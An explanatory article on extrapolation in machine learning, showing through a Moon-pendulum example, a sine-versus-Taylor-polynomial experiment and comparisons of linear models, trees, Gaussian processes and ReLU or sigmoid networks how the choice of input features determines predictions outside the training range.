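# How the choice of input features affects extrapolation in learned models

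## What is extrapolation, and why does it depend on the inputs?

A learned model is a rule for prediction that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs measured quantities with an outcome, and the fitted rule predicts outcomes for new cases from the measured quantities alone. Extrapolation is prediction for cases outside the region that the examples cover. A flood model extrapolates when more rain falls than in any storm on record, and so does a model of twentieth-century weather when applied to the climate of 2090. Accuracy on familiar cases is a poor guide to accuracy on such new ones. How well a model extrapolates depends largely on which quantities the modeller supplies and in what form, which the modeller chooses before fitting begins.

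### The basic terms

A model's input features, or predictors, are the quantities it receives, and its target is the quantity it predicts. Modellers often pass the raw inputs through a feature map first, a fixed function such as a logarithm or a ratio of two measurements. A learning method then searches its model class, the set of functions it can produce, for one that fits the data well. Depending on the method, the class might consist of straight lines, decision trees or neural networks. If φ is the feature map and h is the function the method chooses, the prediction for a raw input x is h(φ(x)).

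In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) treat these choices, together with any transformation of the target, as a single assumption about the process that generated the data, because a feature map is right or wrong only relative to a model class. For example, replacing x with sin x and cos x suits a linear regression on a sine wave, since the wave is a linear function of the new inputs. A method that already builds its functions from waves would gain nothing from the replacement.

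The training range, technically called the support of the training distribution, is the region of input values that the training data cover. A point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability under that distribution. With a finite sample, the analyst has to decide where the region ends. The ecological paper *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions* points out that "past the range" could refer to predictor values, or to locations so far from the surveyed ones that the fitted relation becomes doubtful. It starts from Cook's independent variable hull, the smallest convex set (a region without dents or holes) that contains every data point.

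New cases are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An OOD case need not involve extrapolation. For example, a hospital may begin to see more old patients and fewer young ones, while every age it sees still appears in the training data. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues note in *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) that rigorous guarantees exist for data reweighted in this way, as long as the ratio of the new density to the old one stays bounded. Outside the support of the training data, the old density is zero, so the ratio has no bound. A neural network's performance there can be arbitrarily poor without further knowledge of the problem.

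### Three departures from training

The simplest kind of extrapolation is a single variable moving outside its range in the training data, like the record rainfall. Ecologists call this strict extrapolation, as in *Assessing climate niche similarity between persian fallow deer (Dama mesopotamica) areas*.

A case can also be new even when each of its values is within the range of the training data. Suppose the data contain only cold wet days and hot dry days. A hot wet day is within the range of both temperature and rainfall, but the data contain no day like it. Species distribution models use the conditions at a site to predict whether a species can live there. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) observed in *Here be dragons* that most methods for detecting extrapolation in these models check the range of one variable at a time, so they miss new combinations of familiar values.

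In an extreme case, a model is trained on drug trials that each tested a single drug, then used to predict the effect of several drugs taken together. Let the response to doses x₁ and x₂ be f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + c·x₁x₂. If no sample received both drugs, x₁x₂ is zero throughout training, and every value of c fits the data equally well. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that one can still recover interactions from such data under some strong assumptions. In the paper's model, random noise is added to the weighted doses before the interaction function is applied, and the interaction part of the response must either always rise or always fall as the noise increases. The noise then moves the function's input to values that no single dose reached, so the spread of outcomes under one drug contains information about the effect of two drugs together.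 If the noise is instead added to the finished response, as in classical regression, the spread doesn't contain that information.

The relation between the inputs and the target may also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, two patients with identical charts face different risks if one is at a hospital with a better treatment that the chart does not record.

Let p(x) be the distribution of the inputs and p(y|x) the distribution of the target given the inputs. Statisticians call a change in p(x) a covariate shift if p(y|x) stays the same, and they call a change in p(y|x) a concept shift. An input value beyond its range and a new combination of input values are therefore both covariate shifts, provided that the old relation still holds in the new region. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses the term more broadly, for any change in p(x),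 whereas *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" for a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) the same. The pure sense is the useful one for extrapolation because it isolates cases with a stable relation to learn. Such cases are probably rare outside the laboratory. According to the TableShift paper, almost all real shifts are unknown mixtures of changes in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and target, and in the overall frequency of outcomes.

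### A pendulum on the Moon

For small swings, a pendulum of length L under gravity g has period T = 2π√(L/g). Suppose someone times pendulums between 0.1 and 1 m long on Earth, where g = 9.81 m/s², and fits a model that reproduces these periods perfectly. They then use the model to predict the period of a 0.15 m pendulum on the Moon, where g = 1.62 m/s² and the true period is 1.91 s.

The first model takes only length as input. It learns that the period in seconds is about 2.01 times the square root of the length in metres, so it predicts 0.78 s, less than half the true value, even though 0.15 m lies well inside the training range. The error comes from the coefficient 2.01, which is 2π/√9.81 and therefore assumes the Earth's gravity. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out that a function which respects units can only return a quantity whose units can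 be formed from those of its inputs. Seconds cannot be formed from metres alone, so a formula that computes a period from a length must also depend on a quantity missing from the listed inputs.

The modeller might now add gravity as a second input. Every entry in the new column reads 9.81. Take the family of functions

T = 2π√(L/9.81) · (g/9.81)^a

in which a can be any number. On Earth the last factor is always 1, so every member of the family fits the training data perfectly. On the Moon they part company. With a = 0 the answer is 0.78 s, with a = −½ it is the correct 1.91 s, and with a = +½ it is 0.32 s. The training data cannot choose among them, and the answer depends on the habits of the learning method; a method that disregards constant columns will return 0.78 s again. The extra column has still bought something. Gravity of 1.62 is plainly outside a training range that consists of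 the single value 9.81, so a simple check would now flag the query, where before the failure was silent.

Finally, the model can take the ratio L/g as its only input. This ratio runs from 0.010 to 0.102 s² in the training data and is 0.093 s² for the Moon pendulum, so the query falls inside the training range. An Earth pendulum 0.91 m long has the same ratio and therefore the same period. The model predicts 1.91 s for the Moon pendulum.

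| Inputs | Where the query lies | Departure from training | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.15 m, inside 0.1–1 m | changed relation (concept shift) | 0.78 s |
| L and g | g = 1.62, outside the single value 9.81 | variable beyond its range (covariate shift) | undetermined by the data |
| L/g | 0.093 s², inside 0.010–0.102 s² | none | 1.91 s |

All three rows describe the same pendulum. Whether it lies outside the training range and whether the relation has changed depend on both the pendulum and the coordinates used to describe it.

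Choosing input features can involve leaving variables out or transforming them. Leaving a variable out removes information. A model that uses only length has the same input for equal-length pendulums on the Earth and the Moon, so it cannot predict both periods correctly, however flexible it is and however many Earth pendulums are in the training data. A variable that is included but never varies in training causes a milder version of this problem, because the data contain no information about its effect. Transforming variables changes which cases are close together in the input space. Replacing length L and gravitational acceleration g with the ratio L/g loses their separate values, but the period depends only on the ratio.

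The ratio L/g did not come from the timings. An analyst with the same Earth data could have chosen L/√g instead. The Moon pendulum would still fall inside the training range, beside an Earth pendulum of 0.37 m, and the model would wrongly predict 1.22 s with no warning. Choosing L/g requires prior knowledge, though in this case rather little. As Villar and colleagues note, if a problem involves only a length, an acceleration and a mass, and the answer is a time, units alone force the time to be proportional to √(L/g). Only the constant, 2π, then has to be estimated from the data. Applying the model to the Moon also requires a measurement of g there. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, use the same method to transfer controllers of simulated pendulums from one setting to others, and they explicitly require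 that the length, mass and gravity of the new setting be observable.

### Range as a matter of coordinates

Some changes of coordinates don't affect whether a point counts as extrapolation. Taking the logarithm of one variable preserves the order of its values, so any value above the largest training value stays above it. Combining variables, as in L/g, can change whether a point counts as extrapolation. So can replacing a variable x with periodic features such as (sin x, cos x), which map the intervals from −π to π and from π to 3π onto the same circle.

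A change of coordinates can also turn an out-of-range value into a new combination of familiar values. Netanyahu and colleagues represent a new point as a training point, called the anchor, plus the difference between the two. If training values run from 0 to 10, the value 12 is out of range, but it equals an anchor of 8 plus a difference of 4. Both numbers occur in training, 8 as a data point and 4 as the difference between many pairs of points, but their combination is new. Predicting for new combinations is no easier in general than predicting for out-of-range values, so the method needs further conditions. The main one is that the target is a sum of a few products, each multiplying a function of the anchor by a function of the difference.

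Villar and colleagues tested the effect of coordinates on a harder variant of the pendulum problem, in which two masses hang from springs, one below the other. They trained two neural networks of equal size on the same 30,000 examples, with masses, spring constants and spring lengths between 1 and 2. One network received ordinary measurements, and the other received dimensionless combinations such as the ratio of the two masses. On new in-distribution cases, their average relative errors were 0.0055 and 0.0061, respectively. The researchers then multiplied every input whose units include kilograms by a common factor between 3 and 7. The error rose to 0.3669 with ordinary inputs but only to 0.0089 with dimensionless inputs, because the multiplication leaves the dimensionless inputs unchanged and so did not require the second network to extrapolate. A further test did produce new dimensionless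 inputs by letting the masses, spring constants and lengths vary independently from 1 to 5. The errors were 0.1885 with ordinary inputs and 0.0435 with dimensionless inputs. The dimensionless network was still much more accurate, but its error was about seven times as large as on in-distribution cases.

Beyond the training range, even the line between covariate shift and concept shift becomes unclear. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift becomes arbitrary there. It averages the gap between the old relation and the new one over the new inputs, but Earth data define no relation at g = 1.62, so the "old relation" at that point can be anything. They instead pair new cases with nearby training cases using optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with as little movement as possible, and compare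 the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite number that can be estimated from samples. Under this measure, an unchanging law can register as concept shift. If the Moon pendulum is paired with an Earth pendulum of equal length, the two periods differ by 1.13 s although one formula governs both.

### Plausibility and accuracy

The figure of 1.91 s could be checked with a stopwatch on the Moon, but many of the most important extrapolations can't be checked before people have to act on them. *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico* projects where a plant could grow under future climates. Most of the future area stayed within the individual ranges of the study's seven predictors, although the share with at least one value outside them grew most clearly in the final period under SSP5-8.5, a scenario of very high emissions. The paper adds that even when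 all seven values are familiar, their combination can still be one that was rare or absent in the calibration data. The projected map's accuracy is unknown because nobody can yet compare it with the plant's actual distribution in those decades, and a low error on present-day sites does not show that the map is accurate.

We can check whether such a projection is physically plausible, meaning consistent with known limits, directions and sizes of response. Even without visiting the Moon, we know that its weaker gravity pulls the bob back more slowly and so lengthens the period. That rules out 0.78 s, which is the Earth value, and 0.32 s, which is shorter still. It does not rule out the 1.22 s that came from L/√g. Only the stricter argument from units excludes that value, because it fixes the size of the response as well as its direction. Plausibility is thus a weaker standard than accuracy,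 and it excludes more when people know more about the system.

The knowledge used to choose the inputs may also be incomplete. Villar and colleagues give the example of the light that a perfectly black hot body emits. The wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k can be combined into only one expression with the units of intensity, ckT/λ⁴, up to a numerical factor. With the factor 2, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which fits the measurements extremely well at long wavelengths. At short wavelengths the law still has the right units but is badly wrong. The predicted intensity grows without limit as the wavelength shrinks, so a warm object would radiate infinite energy. This impossible result was a sign that the inputs lacked something, which turned out to be Planck's constant. Because that constant has the same value everywhere, it could never have appeared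 as a varying column in any set of measurements.

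## Can the training data show which inputs will extrapolate?

A modeller with no theory to supply a ratio such as L/g would usually try several sets of inputs and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Aguilar and colleagues argue in their preprint that this procedure is unreliable for extrapolation, because sets of inputs that give equally accurate predictions inside the training range may give very different ones outside it. They support the claim with a theorem and experiments, though the theorem explains less of the experimental results than one might expect.

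### Observational equivalence

Consider two processes, P₁ and P₂, either of which could have produced the training data. Each is a function that gives the true target value for every input x. Aguilar and colleagues call them observationally equivalent on the training range, within a tolerance ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε:

√(E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²]) ≤ ε

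The average E runs over the training distribution only, so the two processes can differ by any amount elsewhere.

Suppose that one of the two did produce the data, in the form of n independent measurements, each equal to the true value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that takes these measurements and picks P₁ or P₂. A rule that always picked P₁ would be right every time if P₁ were true and never if P₂ were, so the paper judges a test by the lower of its two success rates. This worst-case probability of a correct choice is at most

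Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, which is chance level, and approaches 1 as z grows. The expression inside Φ compares the gap between the processes, ε, with σ/√n, the noise that remains after averaging n measurements.

The short proof starts from the fact that the lower of two success rates cannot exceed their average. For a given set of inputs, P₁ and P₂ each predict a list of n values, and the measurements equal one of these lists plus Gaussian noise, which has the same distribution in both cases. The best possible test picks the list nearer to the measurements, and its success rate depends only on the distance between the two lists relative to σ. The squared distance between the lists, averaged over the random choice of inputs, is at most nε². The authors acknowledge that statisticians have long used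 this kind of two-point argument. Their contribution is to apply it to extrapolation.

If ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, then with 100 measurements the expression inside Φ is 10 × 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.25, so no test can guarantee a success rate above about 60%. With 10,000 measurements the expression is 2.5, and the limit rises to about 99%. Reducing σ to 0.02 while keeping 100 measurements would have the same effect. The bound is therefore a serious obstacle only when the dataset is small and noisy.

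But if the agreement is exact, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for every n. For example, a million more timings on Earth would not help anyone choose among the pendulum formulas with different exponents for gravity.

Choosing inputs is in effect guessing which process produced the data. If P₁ is a simple function of certain transformed inputs, a suitable model that receives those inputs will continue P₁ beyond the training range, while a model with other inputs may continue P₂. Cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly fits on one part of the data and scores on the rest, is subject to the same bound because it uses only the same n measurements. The bound holds even for a test that uses the exact formulas of both candidates. A modeller can rarely narrow the candidates to two, so identifying the process is usually harder in practice than the bound implies.

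The result resembles the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible assignment of outcomes. Most of those assignments have no pattern, so an assumption such as smoothness removes the difficulty. Such an assumption is not enough here, because P₁ and P₂ can both be smooth and simple. Data from beyond the old range would resolve the problem.

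### A sine wave and its rival

The paper's main example is y = sin x. Aguilar and colleagues trained two neural networks on 128 noise-free points between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One network received x and the other received sin x and cos x. They were otherwise identical, with five hidden layers of 256 units. The paper reports mean absolute error as a percentage of the target's mean absolute value, so always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Outside it, the error stayed at 0.3% for the network given sin x and cos x but rose to 155.9% for the network given x, whose predictions formed a smooth curve that eventually levelled off.

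One might reply that sin x and cos x are simply the better description of these data. The paper therefore includes a rival process, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of the sine:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

The polynomial's root-mean-square difference from sin x is 0.0016 over the training range, about 0.2% of the size of the wave. Between π and 3π, it is about 230. At x = 3π, sin x is zero and the polynomial is about 796.

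If the true function is the polynomial, no model can extrapolate correctly from sin x and cos x alone. Each input has the same value at x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π, so a model must give the same prediction at both points, but the polynomial is 0.84 at the first and about 57 at the second. The table gives the errors for both possible true functions. The sparse regression in the table fits a polynomial with powers of x up to the ninth and discards terms with negligible weights.

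| Training data | Inputs and method | Error in range | Error beyond range, sine true | Error beyond range, polynomial true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | sin x and cos x, network | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Sine | x, network | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Sine | powers of x, sparse regression | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| Polynomial | powers of x, sparse regression | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
| Polynomial | x, network | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |

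Regression on powers of x recovers the polynomial perfectly from polynomial data. It fits sine data just as well within the training range, but outside that range its predictions are closer to the polynomial than to the sine. The network with plain x fails to extrapolate from either dataset, so leaving the input untransformed was not a safe default.

### How much the experiment proves

The bound cannot explain the 155.9% because it applies to noisy data, and these data had no noise. Without noise, anyone who knew the two formulas could tell them apart from a single training point where they differ, and near x = π they differ by about 0.007. Aguilar and colleagues make the same point. The bound would have mattered with a little noise. At a standard deviation of 0.036, less than 4% of the wave's height, the limit for 128 points would have been about 60%.

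When the network with plain x failed, its predictions matched neither the sine nor the polynomial. A large network can represent countless other functions that fit the 128 points equally well, and the data do not determine which one training will produce. The same problem arises when choosing among a few fixed sets of inputs. In a separate test on sine data with slight noise, cross-validation selected polynomial inputs in almost a fifth of the trials.

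The researchers wrote down the sine first and then supplied sin x and cos x as inputs. Their experiment shows that the choice of inputs matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how someone with only the data could have chosen the right ones.

Another of their experiments used slightly wrong inputs. The target depends on two periodic variables, the training data cover one full period of each, and the network receives sin(ωx) and cos(ωx) for each variable. The correct frequency is ω = 1. With ω = 0.90, the root-mean-square error inside the training range was 0.004, no worse than the 0.008 obtained with the correct frequency. Beyond the range, the error was 0.258 with ω = 0.90 and 0.008 with ω = 1. An error in the other direction was easier to see, because the in-range error rose to 0.071 with ω = 1.10.

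The asymmetry arises because the pair (sin ωx, cos ωx) is a point on a circle, and ω determines how far round the circle the training data go. At ω = 1.10, they go round more than once, so some training cases with different outcomes have identical inputs, and no network can fit them all. At ω = 0.90, they go less than once round, so each case has different inputs and a flexible network can fit them all. Training data can therefore reveal inputs that are identical for cases with different outcomes. With a flexible model, they are much less likely to reveal inputs that keep the training cases distinct but arrange them in a way that leads to wrong predictions outside the training range.

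A wrong choice of inputs raises the error within the training range when the model is too rigid to compensate for it. Aguilar and colleagues also compared y = x² with y = 4^(x−1), which take similar values between x = 1 and x = 2. The first becomes a straight line if one takes logarithms of both x and y, and the second if one takes the logarithm of y alone. With 150 noisy points from y = x², linear regression had an in-range error of 1.0% in the correct form and 3.2% in the incorrect one. When the data came from the exponential, the errors were 1.1% and 3.1%. Choosing the form with the lower error would have been correct both times, and with the first dataset would have avoided an error of over 9,999% between x = 2 and x = 10. Neural networks trained on the same data from y = x² had in-range errors of 1.4% in the correct form and 1.2% in the incorrect one, so the lower error no longer indicated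 the correct form.

### Extrapolation with unlimited data

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger negative result, which holds even with unlimited, noise-free data. The result assumes that the modeller knows the true function exactly at every point of the training range, but knows only that it is continuous outside that range. If the new inputs can fill some region outside the range, then for every predictor and every number c, some continuous function agrees with all the training data and yet makes the predictor's worst-case squared error exceed the best achievable value by at least c. Such a function can follow the known curve to the edge of the training range and then bend away from the predictor as steeply as necessary, because continuity does not limit steepness.

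This result explains the sine experiment better than the bound does, because a large network can approximate almost any continuous curve. The missing assumption is that any two candidate functions that agree on the training range must agree everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues show that this assumption makes extrapolation possible, as long as the data determine the true relation inside the range and there are limits on how the new conditions can alter the inputs.

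Linear regression on a feature map meets the condition. Its candidate functions are weighted sums w₁ν₁(x) + … + wₖνₖ(x), where the functions ν₁ to νₖ are fixed in advance. If none of them is a weighted sum of the others on the training range, the data determine all the weights, and the weights determine the prediction for every x. The pendulum example fails this requirement if the regression also has a constant term, because the gravity column never varies and is therefore a multiple of that term.

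The condition guarantees a single answer, which may still be wrong. The inputs sin x and cos x satisfy it, and so do the first nine powers of x, but the two sets continue the same curve differently. Christiansen and colleagues propose a method for functions that continue in a straight line from the edge of the training range. The sine has a slope of −1 at x = π, so a straight line from there predicts −6.28 at x = 3π, where the true value is 0.

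A limit on steepness is a weaker assumption and gives a range of answers. Suppose the function never changes by more than K per unit of x. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows that two such functions that agree on the training range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. Christiansen and colleagues derive a limit on the excess squared error of 4K²δ², the square of that amount, for new conditions that remove any hidden common influence on inputs and target. For the sine, K is 1, which gives a useful range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the value at 0.1 beyond the edge. At 3π the range is −6.28 to 6.28, which is useless because the sine always lies between −1 and 1. The limit on steepness must also hold outside the training range, where the data cannot confirm it. For example, the Taylor polynomial's slope never exceeds 1 in size between −π and π, but it is more than 850 at 3π.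 Both K and δ depend on the form of the inputs, so transforming x can make the same assumption much stronger or much weaker.

Knowing only that a response is monotonic, meaning that it always rises or always falls as the input increases, can rule out a prediction that moves the wrong way, but it does not determine how large the response will be. If the target always rises, its value at the upper edge of the training range is a lower bound for everything beyond that edge, but there is no upper bound. Shen and Meinshausen note that two rising functions that agree on the training range can differ by any amount outside it.

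### Noise that carries information

Shen and Meinshausen nevertheless obtain a definite answer for monotone functions by assuming that the noise η is added to the input before the function g is applied, so that Y = g(X + η) instead of the standard Y = g(X) + η. The method for drug interactions by Šola, Shen and Bühlmann makes the same assumption.

For example, let g(x) = x² for positive x, let the training range end at x = 2, and let the noise added to x have a median of zero. Since g preserves the order of the noise values, the median outcome at x is g(x), and the 90th percentile of the outcomes is g(x + q), where q is the 90th percentile of the noise. Suppose that the 90th percentile of the outcomes at x = 1 is 2.25. The median outcome is 2.25 at x = 1.5, so q must be 0.5. At x = 2, the 90th percentile of the outcomes is 6.25, so the modeller learns that g(2.5) = 6.25 even though no training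 input is above 2.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that, if g is strictly monotone and smooth enough and the noise can take arbitrarily large values, the distribution of outcomes inside the training range determines the distribution for every input beyond it. Under the standard form of noise, the same assumptions about g leave the predictions free to differ without limit. Their method, engression, trains a neural network that takes x together with random numbers and produces simulated outcomes. Its training loss is

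E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are now independent random draws, unrelated to the tolerance above. The first term pulls simulated outcomes towards the observed ones, and the second rewards spread among the simulated outcomes. Together they are smallest when the simulated distribution matches the real one. Ordinary least squares fits only the average outcome, and so discards the spread that the example relies on.

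In a demonstration on air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen predicted nitrogen oxides from hydrocarbons, training only on the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon levels. They fitted networks with three to nine layers, ten times each. Engression and least squares did about equally well within the training range. Beyond it, the least-squares predictions varied widely between fits, and more so for deeper networks. The engression predictions stayed close to the data for some distance and then drifted moderately. Some such limit is expected, because any finite dataset has a largest noise value, and the data give direct evidence about g only as far beyond the training range as that noise value reaches.

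Engression also shows that the bound of Aguilar and colleagues depends on where noise enters. In their setting noise enters after the function, so more of it always makes the two processes harder to tell apart. When noise enters before the function, more of it can help, because it brings outcomes from further outside the range into the training data. The training data provide some evidence about which setting applies, but it is not conclusive. If the noise enters first, for instance, outcomes should spread out more where g is steep, but noise added afterwards could produce the same pattern if its size varied with x. In the quadratic models that Shen and Meinshausen analyse in detail, engression reverts to a straight-line fit when its assumption about the noise is false.

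### Data from several environments

All of these arguments concern data from a single range of conditions. Data from several environments can separate processes that are exactly equivalent in one of them. For example, gravity is about half a percent weaker at the equator (9.78 m/s²) than near the poles (9.83 m/s²). At either place alone, a formula for a pendulum's period that ignores gravity can match the correct formula exactly, so extra timings don't help to tell them apart. Now suppose someone times one-metre pendulums at both places, half at each, with a timing error of 0.05 s. The two formulas then differ by about 0.0026 s on average. The best test between them would be right about 60% of the time with 100 timings and more than 99% of the time with 10,000.

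Data from several environments can also reveal that an input is missing. A model that uses only length would need a coefficient of 2.009 at the equator and 2.004 near the poles, from which the modeller can infer that something besides length matters. Invariance methods, which look for relations that hold in every environment, use such discrepancies to choose among inputs. Aguilar and colleagues accept that data from several environments can supply the information that a single range lacks.

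Extrapolating from Earth to the Moon would still require an assumption. Timings at gravities between 9.78 and 9.83 m/s² determine the exponent of gravity only if the period depends on a power of gravity, and many other curves match the correct one over such a narrow range. Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version of this limitation. They consider an environmental variable, such as altitude, that affects the inputs through an unknown continuous function, and a hidden factor that affects both the inputs and the target. Even if the modeller knows that the target depends linearly on the inputs, every predictor other than the true causal relation can have an arbitrarily large error at unseen values of the environmental variable, because nobody knows how far those values will move the inputs. The same problem can arise when the environments are separate categories, such as hospitals,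 because a new hospital may have patients outside the range of all the earlier ones.

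## How do different kinds of model behave beyond their training range?

When the training data are consistent with more than one continuation of a curve, the learning method determines which one the model produces. Each model class extrapolates according to the form of its functions, so a modeller can often predict how it will behave before fitting anything. For example, suppose several models are trained on noise-free points from y = x², spaced evenly between x = 1 and x = 2, and then used to predict y at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

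### Lines, trees and Gaussian processes

Linear regression fits y = a + bx and keeps the same slope b however far x is from the training data. The best line through these points has a slope of 3, the average slope of the curve over the training range, and gives 27.8 at x = 10.

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is below 1.7, and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. Every x above the last split falls into the last box, so the tree predicts slightly less than 4 at x = 10 and the same at x = 1,000. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction is also constant beyond the edge of the training range. Because it averages training outcomes, a forest never predicts an outcome larger than the largest one in its training data. With several inputs, the prediction is constant only in the variable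 that is outside its training range. If rainfall is outside its range but temperature is not, the forest's prediction can still vary with temperature.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw. The modeller specifies its prior mean m and a kernel k(x, x′), which determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Given training inputs x₁ to xₙ, the prediction is

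m + α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

where the weights αᵢ depend only on the training data. The squared-exponential kernel, a common choice, is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²). It shrinks to zero once x is many length scales ℓ away from the data, so every term but the first vanishes and the prediction returns to m. If m is the average training outcome, the fitted curve climbs to 4 at the edge and eventually falls back to 2.3. Other kernels behave differently: a linear kernel gives a straight line, and a periodic one repeats.

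### Neural networks

A unit in a neural network computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to z. The ReLU activation returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Along any straight path through the input space, z changes at a constant rate for each first-layer unit, so each switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of straight lines and zeros, so it is also a straight line. A ReLU network that fits x² closely has a slope of about 4 at x = 2. If it keeps that slope, it predicts about 36 at x = 10, where x² is 100.

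Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared three activation functions by fitting x² between −3 and 3 with networks of 64 hidden units. Beyond that range, the ReLU network's output grew in a straight line, while x² curves upwards. The sigmoid network levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because the sigmoid function always lies between 0 and 1. Both plateaus are well above 9, the value of x² at the edge of the range, because some units were still rising where the data ended.

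The third activation was GELU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU and is standard in transformers, the networks behind most language models. A single GELU unit flattens on one side, but the trained network's output grew on both sides because fitting a symmetric target generally requires units that face in both directions. At x = 200, the network returned about 1,100, while the target, x², was 40,000.

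A formula from Domingos helps explain why networks and Gaussian processes differ. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) restates it and extends it to the randomised training methods used in practice. For a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the final prediction at x equals the prediction before training plus a sum over the training points. Each point contributes its errors during training, weighted by its similarity to x. This similarity measures how much a small parameter change that moves the output at one point also moves it at the other.

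With a squared-exponential kernel, similarity decreases with distance. In a ReLU network, a first-layer weight affects the output in proportion to the input it multiplies, so similarity grows with distance and the prediction can grow too. With tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, similarity levels off. The formula assumes a differentiable model, so applying it to ReLU networks, which have kinks, is a heuristic.

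Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process time series, have an upper limit on their output. At each time step, every component of the network's hidden state is a number between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the output is the usual weighted sum b + w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ of these components, it cannot exceed b + |w₁| + … + |wₘ| for any input. Training sets the weights and therefore this limit, which may be well above the largest output value in the training data.

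| Model | Behaviour beyond the range | Prediction at x = 10 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on x | keeps its slope | 27.8 |
| Decision tree or forest | keeps the value at the edge | just under 4 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | returns to its prior mean | 2.3 if x = 10 is many length scales away |
| ReLU network | becomes a straight line | about 36 |
| Sigmoid or tanh network, LSTM | levels off | bounded, depends on the fitted weights |
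| Linear regression of log y on log x | keeps its power law | 100 |

Networks with many inputs can behave differently from those in the table. According to Rocha and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found that predictions on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs tended towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best single answer for the whole training set. Rocha and colleagues attribute this trend to bounded outputs and to layers that rescale signals inside the network. They restrict their own claim of unlimited growth to networks with neither.

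### Straight lines along rays

A finite ReLU network must eventually become linear, but the argument from switches doesn't show how soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how quickly this happens under idealised conditions. They assumed a two-layer network, squared-error loss, and the neural tangent kernel regime. In that regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and is trained by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, which makes training equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel.

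Let v be any direction from the origin. The theorem states that, as t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥh

for every h > 0, where the slope βᵥ depends on the direction and on the training data. The average slope between the two points is within ε of βᵥ once t is of the order of 1/ε. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range had an R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The networks failed to continue quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings they did continue |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which bends at the axes but is linear along every ray.

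A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear, because βᵥ can differ from one direction to another. With a single input, a network can compute 2·max(0, x) − c·max(0, −x), which equals 2x for positive x and cx for negative x. If all the training inputs are positive, they contain no information about c. Linear regression avoids this problem because it uses the same slope for positive and negative x.

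Xu and colleagues proved that the network's predictions converge to a linear target everywhere as the number of training points grows, if the training data cover every direction. This means that the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, as a box around the origin does. In their experiments, the error was small for such data and much larger when some inputs had only one sign or when one input was constant, as gravity is in the pendulum timings from Earth.

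Lengths, masses and rainfall totals are never negative, so raw measurements of them violate the condition. Subtracting the mean from each input and from the target moves the origin into the middle of the data, which often satisfies the condition. This routine step can therefore change how a ReLU network extrapolates, but it doesn't change the predictions of a linear regression with a constant term.

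### When a feature map helps

The continuation of a model applies to the inputs it receives, so a feature map can change what that continuation means for the raw variables. Let f be the true function, φ the feature map and ψ an invertible transformation of the target, such as a logarithm. Suppose the model class contains a function h for which

h(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x))

at every x, including those outside the training range, and suppose training finds this h. Undoing ψ then gives f(x) exactly, so the model makes no error anywhere. Aguilar and colleagues state this as a lemma. For a power law y = axᵝ, taking logarithms gives log y = log a + β log x, which is a straight line in log x. Linear regression can represent it, and two different noise-free points determine both coefficients.

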